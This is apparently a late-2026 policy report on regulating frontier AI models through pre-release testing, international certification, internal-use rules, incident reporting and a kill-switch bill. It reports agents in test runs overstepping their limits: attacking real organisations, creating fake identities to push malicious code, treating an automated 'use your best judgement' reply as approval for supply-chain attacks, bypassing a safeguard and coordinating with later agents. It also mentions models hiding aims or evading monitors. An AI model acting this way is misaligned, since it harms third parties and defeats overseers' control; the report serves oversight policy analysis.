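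No AI evaluator had worked under any of these laws by 4 December 2026, so the evidence for the remedies comes from other industries, such as aviation. There may also be too few evaluators for the remedies to work. Anthropic concedes that a mature independent evaluation sector does not yet exist. Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to hire an evaluator would begin only a year after the Commerce Department had licensed one able to take a client, so it would never begin if no firm qualified. If only two firms qualified, rotation would return each developer to its old evaluator after one term. Officials would also hesitate to revoke either firm's licence, because every developer would then depend on the other.

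## The case for international testing and certification

A new model can reach users in a hundred countries on its first day, and most of those countries have nobody who could test it. The harm can also cross borders. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A law on which models companies may sell in Australia might not have stopped the breach, since an agent can reach a website from a computer anywhere.

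Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, asks why Britain and the United States should have the assurance of testing before release when the other 191 countries do not. The count ignores the EU's AI Office, but the complaint is fair for most of the world. In June, the US government let about a hundred American institutions regain access to Anthropic's strongest model. The government alone chose who could use the model to find flaws in their software, and banks in other countries had to wait.

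If every country built its own institute, the developer would face a greater risk of theft. Suppose 20 governments each want to test M with its safeguards off, and each arrangement carries a 1 per cent chance that somebody steals the model. The chance of at least one theft is then about 18 per cent. The 20 institutes would also pay to repeat much the same tests.

Countries that set their own rules may also weaken them to compete for AI developers. A country that requires a 30-day review may lose a developer's data centres and jobs to a neighbour that requires none, and may then drop its own review. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) argues that where states have reasons to undercut each other, an international body may need to monitor whether they comply with common standards.

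AI rules already differ between jurisdictions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that most jurisdictions address the same four functions in similar terms but differ on nearly everything else, including which models they cover. Only the EU and South Korea use a numerical threshold, and South Korea's is ten times higher. If training a model took 5 × 10^25 operations, the EU would presume that it posed a systemic risk, but South Korea's safety duties would not apply to it.

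### An inspectorate on the nuclear model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors into nuclear facilities to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. Accascina wants the United Nations to have a similar technical presence where companies build frontier models. This would give countries with no AI industry an assurance they could not get on their own.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) sets out how an international AI agency could grow in stages. National institutes would first run evaluations and build up their network. Governments would agree on safeguards at AI summits, and the agency would begin to monitor compliance. Trial inspections of data centres would come last.

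Data centres are a sensible place to look because frontier training needs huge numbers of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. Belfield notes that only one to three companies can perform many of the steps in making these chips, while each of the controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. An inspector could therefore start with sales records. Inside a known data centre, the inspector could send a cryptographic puzzle to chips chosen at random. A chip busy with an undeclared training run might not answer in time. If a secret run used 5 per cent of the data centre's chips, a random sample of 50 would have about a 92 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

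The puzzle reveals nothing about what a chip is computing, which protects trade secrets but means the inspector learns only that somebody is training a large model. Finding out whether the model could help a terrorist would still require testing it.

The state where M's developer is based would grant access by signing a treaty and passing a law that required the company to admit inspectors. The IAEA's member states fund its work, mostly through annual contributions, and members would probably fund an AI agency the same way unless they charged developers a fee. Belfield proposes that only states whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips, so a state that refused to grant access would be cut off from them.

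That penalty would hurt a country that buys its chips abroad. It would hurt the United States much less, because American companies design the chips, and its effect on China would weaken over time, because China is trying to build its own. The nuclear system has a similar gap. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections in states without nuclear weapons, but the five nuclear powers it recognises accept them only voluntarily. An AI treaty with the same exception would not require inspections in the United States and China, the two countries that most need them.

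Belfield's whole scheme also depends on frontier training continuing to need enormous computing power. If better algorithms let a developer train M on a tenth of the chips, or spread the training over many small sites, inspectors could easily miss it.

### Certifying regulators instead of companies

A less intrusive design leaves testing to national authorities and has an international body check their work. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack summarise their 2023 plan for an International AI Organization, which would certify that a country's rules and enforcement meet international standards. Its members would ban imports of goods containing AI from uncertified countries, and might also stop selling those countries chips. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), the organisation could be part of the UN or independent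 of it.

Civil aviation already works roughly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits governments. A "significant safety concern" in ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* means that a state supervises its aviation industry too weakly, not necessarily that any particular airline is unsafe. Other countries then decide how to respond. According to the *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024), the US regulator, the FAA, puts a foreign aviation authority in Category 1 if its oversight of airlines that serve the United States complies with ICAO's standards, and in Category 2 if it does not. Aviation Week reports that the FAA's auditors look at eight areas, including the country's aviation law, the training of its technical staff and how it resolves safety problems.

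Mexico failed in May 2021 and was downgraded to Category 2. According to Mexico News Daily's *A year later and Mexico hasn't yet recovered* (2022), the downgrade stopped Mexican airlines from adding new flights to the United States and was still in place almost a year later. Airlines that had done nothing wrong lost business because of their regulator, which gave them a good reason to lobby for better oversight.

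For AI, an auditor might visit the regulator in M's home country and check whether it has the legal power to demand access to a model, whether it has enough qualified evaluators and whether it follows up the faults they find. The auditor could also repeat a few of the tests. M's developer would give access only to its home regulator, instead of to 20 institutes as in the earlier example, and the international body might never need access to M. The home country's taxpayers or its developers would pay for the tests, so the members would have to fund only a small audit staff.

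A state that refused certification would lose trade, but broader trade bans are harder to enforce. *International Governance of Civilian AI* proposes letting member states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. For example, if engineers in Stuttgart used an AI model to write a car's brake software, and the model's home country lost its certificate, the car might be illegal to import. A customs officer couldn't tell this by looking at the car. A ban on selling the model itself would be much easier to enforce, but it would still allow imports of other goods made with that country's AI.

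The harder problem is that the other countries depend on the one most likely to fail. If the standard required a legal power to test models before release, the United States and Britain would both fail today. The members would have to give up American models or lower the standard until the United States met it. Mexico needed the American market, but in AI most countries need the United States more than it needs them. Trager and colleagues think that a few major players could begin with a partial consensus and draw others in, which seems right if the United States is one of those players but doubtful otherwise.

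Their proposal leaves out military and intelligence systems, which they expect to need a different approach. A certified regulator could therefore examine M before its public release while a version for the defence ministry went unexamined.

### Accepting another country's tests

Under mutual recognition, one country's institute tests a model and the others accept the result, so no new organisation is needed. The developer gives that institute access, either by agreement or because its home law requires it. The institute sends its report abroad, but the model stays where it is. The testing country pays unless the others agree to share the cost. A state that stays out loses only the reports, so mutual recognition gives a country with lax rules no reason to tighten them.

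Relying on one institute's tests also spreads its mistakes. If the American institute has a 50 per cent chance of catching a fault in model M and nine other countries rely on its result, all ten countries have the same 50 per cent chance of letting the fault through together. A second institute with the same catch rate, working independently, would raise the chance of catching it to 75 per cent. The gain would be smaller in practice because real institutes share software and methods, but it is still a good reason for at least two of them to test the most dangerous models.

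### What the network of institutes has done

Mutual recognition works only if a pass in one country means the same as a pass in another. A group of institutes has been working on this since November 2024, first as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, not including China: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

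The members have published three joint testing exercises. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes the first, in November 2024. The members ran the model on two testing platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and documented settings such as limits on the length of its answers, so that they could discuss how differences in method affected the results. Even small differences in settings can change a verdict. If one institute cuts M off after 200 words and another allows 2,000, the first may record a failure on a task that M can do.

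The second exercise, in February 2025, looked at how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry. An international group has an advantage here, because a tester in London is unlikely to notice that a filter lets through a request in Swahili that it would block in English. The network has since agreed that evaluations should take languages and cultures into account.

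The third exercise, published in July 2025, concerned agents. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The United States, where most leading developers are based, does not appear among the participants in the second or third exercise.

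The members ran these exercises to improve their methods, and they are still some way from relying on each other's results. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports agreement that evaluators should state their objectives, include estimates of uncertainty and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. But attendees at the network's 2025 meeting could not agree on how flexible a standard report should be. Secrecy is another obstacle. The Canadian institute argues for openness but would withhold sensitive material on weapons and cyber-attacks, so a foreign institute could not fully check the results that matter most.

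The network finished its first guide to best practice at its 2026 meeting in Seoul. The guide covers how to choose benchmarks, make evaluations comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. It is mainly for third-party evaluators, so it could help private firms under the licensing laws as much as governments.

### How Britain lost and regained access

Two members of the network quarrelled over access in September 2026. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September after giving the model to American testers but not to AISI. ITPro reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its testing before release. British officials told the Financial Times that they saw a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

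The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to what its director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. On 22 September OpenAI and Anthropic launched several more models, and Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold them from AISI until US authorities had finished testing. Withholding models had at first looked like one company's decision, but an unnamed senior official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, US officials either finished testing Astra early enough for AISI to run its own tests before release, or did not apply the policy consistently.

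A rule that the United States tests first can leave other countries no time to test a model before its release. Suppose M's developer gives American testers 30 days and plans to release the model on the thirty-first. AISI can then start only after M is public, unless the developer delays the release for Britain. Britain could have relied on the American results instead, but the US centre no longer published its evaluations, so British officials would have needed to see them privately.

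Narayan announced in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October that Britain had kept its access. NDTV Profit calls this a reversal of American policy and cites a Telegraph report that Narayan had lobbied for it. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Accounts differ on how much access Britain had lost. Infosecurity Magazine writes that the Trump administration had blocked every testing body outside the United States, while The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan named only one model, Gemini 4 Argon. It is made by Google, which was not one of the two companies in Politico's report.

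The dispute shows that a country without its own frontier developers needs the consent of both the company and the company's government to test a frontier model. AISI did not get the model despite its good relations with Anthropic and, according to Bloomberg, more money than any other government agency that regularly tests these models. A British law requiring testing would have bound only the company. If Washington had told Anthropic to keep the model in the United States, the company would have had to defy its own government or stay out of Britain. The law might then have kept the model out of Britain without getting it tested.

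A company's choice would depend partly on the market's value. Suppose M's developer earns $40 billion a year, 4 per cent of it in Britain and 30 per cent in all the network's members outside the United States. A month out of Britain would cost it about $130 million, and a month out of all those countries would cost it $1 billion. The larger loss would give the developer a much stronger reason to ask the White House for an exception. This is a good argument for certification by a group of countries, even if the United States did not join at first. Kenya could not easily have settled the matter alone, as Britain did through ministers and a royal summit.

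### What the United States and China have agreed

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke to the UN Security Council on 23 September, while the British dispute continued. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for common standards for model testing and an international system for reporting serious incidents. France wanted an international framework, and China's ambassador called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulator and said governments should build their own expertise and share best practices. His position is compatible with the network of institutes but not with an inspectorate.

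OpenAI had called two days earlier for a US-led international coalition (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*). Washington might accept such a coalition more readily than a UN agency. The coalition would also put the United States in a strong position to judge other countries' regulators while controlling their access to American companies' models.

The United States and China announced a narrower arrangement on 25 and 26 September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely except in what they call the technology. The two countries set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Neither quoted passage mentions inspections or common tests.

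On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for joint efforts against AI's safety risks. Neither account reports an agreement on testing.

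Three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's remote access to advanced chips. Belfield's scheme offers chips as the reward for accepting inspection, but China would have little reason to trust such an offer from a government that restricts chips to stay ahead.

The incident channel is the more practical part of the agreement, though much of it is still undecided. Two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be to require an alert. He thought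 an agent breaking into systems in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber-attack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that quietly copied a Chinese ministry's files would call for an alert under Triolo's test but perhaps not under Chan's. Under either test, American officials could share only what they knew, and Congress had not yet passed a law requiring frontier developers to report incidents to them.

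## The case against making release the point of control

Most of the schemes described so far are tied to the day a company releases its model. Some critics think lawmakers should focus less on models and more on what people do with them. Others accept that a model can be dangerous in itself but think release is too late to check it, because the company's staff may already have been using it for months.

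### Harm depends on use

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in AI Snake Oil, that whether a model's output is harmful usually depends on how people use it. A phishing email may say only that a deadline is close and ask the reader to click on a link. The harmful content is on the linked page, which the model has no access to. To stop a model from writing such emails, its developer would have to stop it from writing ordinary work emails too. Similarly, most of a bioterrorist's questions would be about general synthetic biology, so a model that reliably refused to answer them would be useless to biologists. Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

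On this view, people could always misuse M, so a test before release cannot rule misuse out. Narayanan and Kapoor want defences where attacks arrive, such as email scanners and lists of malicious websites. They would still test models to warn defenders of what attackers will soon be able to do. They also want to measure marginal risk, the harm a model adds to what people can already do without it. By that measure, the June order against Fable 5 looks hard to justify if Anthropic is right that eight other models could write the same exploit.

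Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They object to restrictions that act on predicted harm, fall on companies instead of criminals, and bypass the normal lawmaking process. The United States once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later dropped the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend money on resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from an attack, including rewards for people who report software flaws, security testing for hospitals and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These measures help wherever the attack comes from. They admit that the US government has been bad at this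 work, which is one reason restrictions on companies look attractive.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay, argues that some protections work best in the model and others in the product or its surroundings. This seems right, and the incidents of summer 2026 support it. No user had asked the agents to break into other companies' systems, so there was no malicious user to punish under a law against misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about misuse, and say their argument applies less strongly to accidents.

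McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe a related divide among engineers. Traditional safety engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. Nobody can list all the conditions in which a general-purpose model will be used, so a regulator that looked only at uses would always have new ones to assess.

Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare. So their case against licensing and prior approval is compatible with having an institute test a model and tell hospitals and software companies what it found.

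### Who can afford a review

Another objection is that review protects large companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that only a handful of companies were present when US officials discussed the unpublished framework in August. Smaller developers fear that customers will prefer models that seem to have government approval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

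The cost of taking part could have the same effect. If preparing for a review cost $2 million, a start-up with an annual budget of $20 million would spend a tenth of it, while a company with revenue of $40 billion would spend a negligible share. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another think tank, wrote that unexplained export controls would make companies "slow-walk new models", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*.

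Supporters of review can address the concern about cost by exempting small developers, as the FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold does. An exemption doesn't help a small company that wants the same approval as its rivals, but a government could publish its criteria and let anyone apply. There is little evidence from Europe on whether regulation slows releases. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had delayed or prevented releases, and linked Europe's higher regulatory barriers to data protection law. But its data covered only ten months of the Act's rules on general-purpose models, all before the Commission could enforce them.

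Much of this objection applies to reviews that are secret, arbitrary or too broad. A narrow review with published rules would meet those complaints, though it would not satisfy people who oppose any official role in releasing software.

### Models in use before release

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before launching it. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, estimates in *Under the Radar* that in early 2026 the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones.

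A model can be more dangerous inside the company than outside it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that staff often use versions that refuse nothing, and that these may be able to change the company's code or start training runs. The main worry in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) is a model that hides its aims while helping to build its successor. The successor could already be compromised by the time an outside tester saw it. Theft is a simpler danger. A spy who copied M before its release would have a better hacking tool than the people defending American infrastructure.

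Existing rules mostly don't cover models before release. A model that never leaves the company never triggers the 30-day window in Executive Order 14409. The June export controls applied to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by name, so foreign staff could have kept using a more capable successor, as the America First Policy Institute notes. Safe Superintelligence, which an OpenAI co-founder started, has never released a model.

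The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has a similar gap. It would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code and weights, but it defines deployment as giving access to anyone outside the company. Its ban on deploying a model without complying would therefore never apply to a model used only by the developer's own staff. Officials would also have to know the model existed before they could ask for it.

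The law is less certain in Europe. The AI Act covers AI systems that a provider puts into service "for own use in the Union", and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that this could include a developer's own internal systems. If so, the Act might apply when engineers in Dublin use M, but not when only those in San Francisco do. Kwon and Casper note that even then, the detailed model report is due only when M goes on the market.

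California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act address internal use directly, requiring large developers to send officials confidential quarterly summaries of its risks. Both laws also require developers to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. The developer decides when a change to the model is big enough to disclose. Suppose a developer makes a new version of a model every week, and each version's success rate on a hacking test is one percentage point higher than the last. If the developer treats a rise of five points between versions as big enough to disclose, the model could improve by 13 points in a quarter without any single change reaching that threshold.

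These objections are reasons to start review sooner, not to abandon it. The America First Policy Institute offers three ways to do so. The government could extend the voluntary framework to unreleased models, require companies to hand over their best models as soon as those models reach a set score, or ask for monthly reports on what the models can do. The reports would be cheapest, but officials would have to trust that they were accurate.

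The US framework seems to take the opposite approach. Nolan writes that companies were reportedly told to submit models that were nearly ready for launch, but that staff access to a model would be limited during its review. That could restrain internal use for up to 30 days, but it also gives companies a reason not to volunteer. Anthropic says AI writes more than 80 per cent of its code, and a company like that might object more to losing its best model for a month than to a late launch.

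Supporters of review at release argue that it is practical because everybody can see a release. Internal use grows gradually, from one experiment to a tool the whole company relies on, and no particular day marks the change. Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could begin when a model does important work or when it has used a set amount of computing power. The first trigger fits the risk but is hard for outsiders to check, while the second is easier to check but may cover the wrong models. A regulator could also refuse to let M go on sale until its developer had shown that it followed the rules on internal use. That would be a strong threat to most companies, but not to one that preferred to use its best model only internally.

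### Weights that anyone can copy

A regulator cannot recall published weights, and the weights may come from a country outside its jurisdiction. US officials were debating in August whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, according to *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Officials could bar American companies from hosting Kimi K3, but a criminal abroad could still run it. Nolan's sources say the voluntary framework excludes open-weight models.

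Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that restricting the leading closed models can delay public access to dangerous capabilities by only a few months, since open models soon catch up. To delay it longer, governments would have to restrict what researchers may publish.

Supporters of review could reply that even a few months' warning is useful. Suppose officials receive M 30 days before release, and an open model matches it five months after release. If officials warn software companies immediately, defenders have about six months to fix flaws before anyone can download a model equally capable of attacking their software. When a regulator has authority over the developer of an open model, checking the model before publication matters more than it would for a closed one, because published weights cannot be recalled. National review is therefore still worth having, even though open weights are a good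 reason not to rely on it.

### Reporting incidents and near misses

Some alternatives would take effect later, after an incident or near miss. Aviation authorities learn from near collisions, and an AI regulator could learn from an agent that tried and failed to leave its test environment. Mackenzie Arnold of the LawAI think tank says voluntary reports have proved insufficient and wants mandatory reporting and the power to investigate serious cases.

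SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and the RAISE Act gives them 72 hours, but both require a report within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, and cites doubts about whether US state laws could handle similar events.

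The British government is considering whether to use its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before the House of Lords in the autumn, to improve how serious AI incidents and near misses are identified and reported. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told ITPro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*) that the announcement contained no new power, timetable or duty on developers. She said the duty to report might fall only on the victims, meaning the operators of essential services. In that case, if M's agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital would have to report it, perhaps without knowing that an AI was responsible. If M tried to leave a laboratory and failed, there would be no victim to report it.

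A regulator that relies on reporting must wait for a failure and for somebody to notice it, so reporting doesn't replace review. But it provides evidence that review lacks about how models behave in real work.

### Liability

A government could also leave developers free to release models and make them pay for any resulting harm. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have a moral responsibility to bear some of the cost of misuse, but say the law has no good way to make them. They point to the principle that responsibility should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply.

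Suppose scams written with an AI model cost victims $50 million a year. Email companies could block most of them for $5 million, while the model's developer could do so only by making the model refuse to write emails, which would cost its users $500 million. The duty to block scams should then fall on the email companies. But the developer has the model's usage logs, so it can most cheaply spot a customer who requests 10,000 nearly identical messages. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse.

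The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) urges caution about expanding liability. It argues that new technologies in America have often grown where the law limited lawsuits, as with Covid vaccines and rocket launches. Liability fails for catastrophes, as supporters of review point out, so it is a better substitute for review where the harm is small enough to compensate.

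### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would let the government stop a model after release. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to a system if the computing power used to develop it cost more than $100 million at market prices, and if the company running it offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

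Such a company would have to be able to cut off individual users, stop the model from answering and shut it down. It would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. These incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. They also include cases where nobody is hurt, such as when a model sabotages an instruction to shut down or hides its actions from a monitor.

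Once an incident had occurred, the homeland security secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, warn users and confirm that it had obeyed, which the department would check. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

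Fines would be up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million for defying an emergency order. A developer earning $40 billion a year from M would take in about $110 million a day, so the larger fine alone might not make it obey. The secretary could also refer the case to the attorney general, who could ask a court to intervene.

The bill is compatible with review, since M could go through a 30-day test and still be ordered to shut down later. Supporters of review would say that the shutdown power needs to be paired with review, because officials could use the power only after an incident. The bill was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu wanted it passed before the session ended in early January. MINT Research (2026) reports that a podcast panel questioned whether Homeland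 Security was the right department to hold the power.

The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, which came to light two days before the bill was introduced. It covers only incidents that happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began in a test. OpenAI's agents had also used an unreleased model. The bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents left it. Congress could settle the question by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment. Removing the exclusion entirely would go too far, because developers would then have to report every exercise in which they deliberately provoked a model into misbehaving.

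## Whether tests before release tell a regulator enough

Every plan for reviewing a model before release assumes testers would find what a regulator needs to know. Most of the public evidence on this comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its results are fairly good evidence of what a model can do, but much weaker evidence of what it won't do.

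### What government tests have found

AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to test whether a model could carry out a whole cyber-attack. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model finished in 6 of 10. The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended company.

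AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra broke it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that AISI had also disabled a Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation, and that a router error let the models reach protected internal services from the start. A criminal using the public version would face more obstacles. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn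 of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

A test in July 2026 produced evidence about models' behaviour, which AISI had not set out to measure. AISI ran cyber challenges 122 times with seven models, gave them internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. In one case, an agent created fake identities to get malicious code approved. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

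The set-up was partly to blame. In a number of runs, AISI had worded the task wrongly, so it appeared to have no permitted solution, but some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote on his blog that attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising" with internet access on and the classifiers off. OpenAI points out that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. However, nobody had specifically told the agents not to deceive people online.

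AISI next studied the same behaviour in a simulation that touched no live systems, again with the cyber classifiers off. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people will install, in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often sent a request for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. It still attacked occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope explicitly to the listed local systems.

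OpenAI tested a similar tendency and got the opposite ranking. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in this test, also run without the safeguards used in the public product, Sol went beyond the permitted targets in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none. Both results could be right, because the tests differed. OpenAI gave the models difficult or impossible tasks based on what it had learned from the Hugging Face breach, while AISI gave them a summary of earlier failed attempts and a tempting route through other people's software. But if a regulator had seen only one set of results, its view of which model was safer would have depended on which set it saw.

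Public American results are scarcer. In one, which AISI reported in July, the British and American institutes jointly found that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability.

### How much a clean result proves

One success is enough to prove that a model can do something, but no number of clean runs proves that it never will. Assume that M breaks its instructions in a fixed share of runs, *p*, and that the runs are independent. The chance of 10 clean runs in a row is then (1 − *p*)^10. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

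(1 − *p*)^10 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

A tester who sees no failures in 10 runs can rule out only failure rates above about 26 per cent. A model that attacked in 6.3 per cent of runs, as Sol did in AISI's simulation, would make no attacks in 10 runs about half the time.

To rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, a tester needs 299 runs without a failure, because 0.99^299 is just below 0.05. Ruling out 0.1 per cent takes 2,995. The computing is affordable. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so 299 such runs would cost about $50,000 and take about ten days with 20 copies of the model working at once. Checking what the model did is harder, since an expert who needed an hour for each run would take about eight working weeks.

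Even a 1 per cent failure rate may be far too high for a model with millions of users. OpenAI simulated 54,218 tasks and recorded 34 serious flags for Astra, or about one in 1,600, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In one case the model modified a script to get round a safeguard. A test of 299 runs would have a more than 80 per cent chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 1,600 runs. Break-ins were rarer still in Anthropic's review, which found three in more than 141,000 test runs. At that rate, a tester would need about 140,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

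These calculations also depend on the runs being independent and resembling real use. In AISI's July test, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them, so the 10 bad runs were not independent. Similarly, 299 repetitions of a hacking task would show little about how M behaves when it manages email. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

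Small samples also make it hard to compare models. The earlier version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer version in 6 of 10. If the two were equally able, the newer one would get at least six of the nine successes about 18 per cent of the time by chance. AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence of progress, because the newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and no earlier model had finished it.

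### Models that recognise a test

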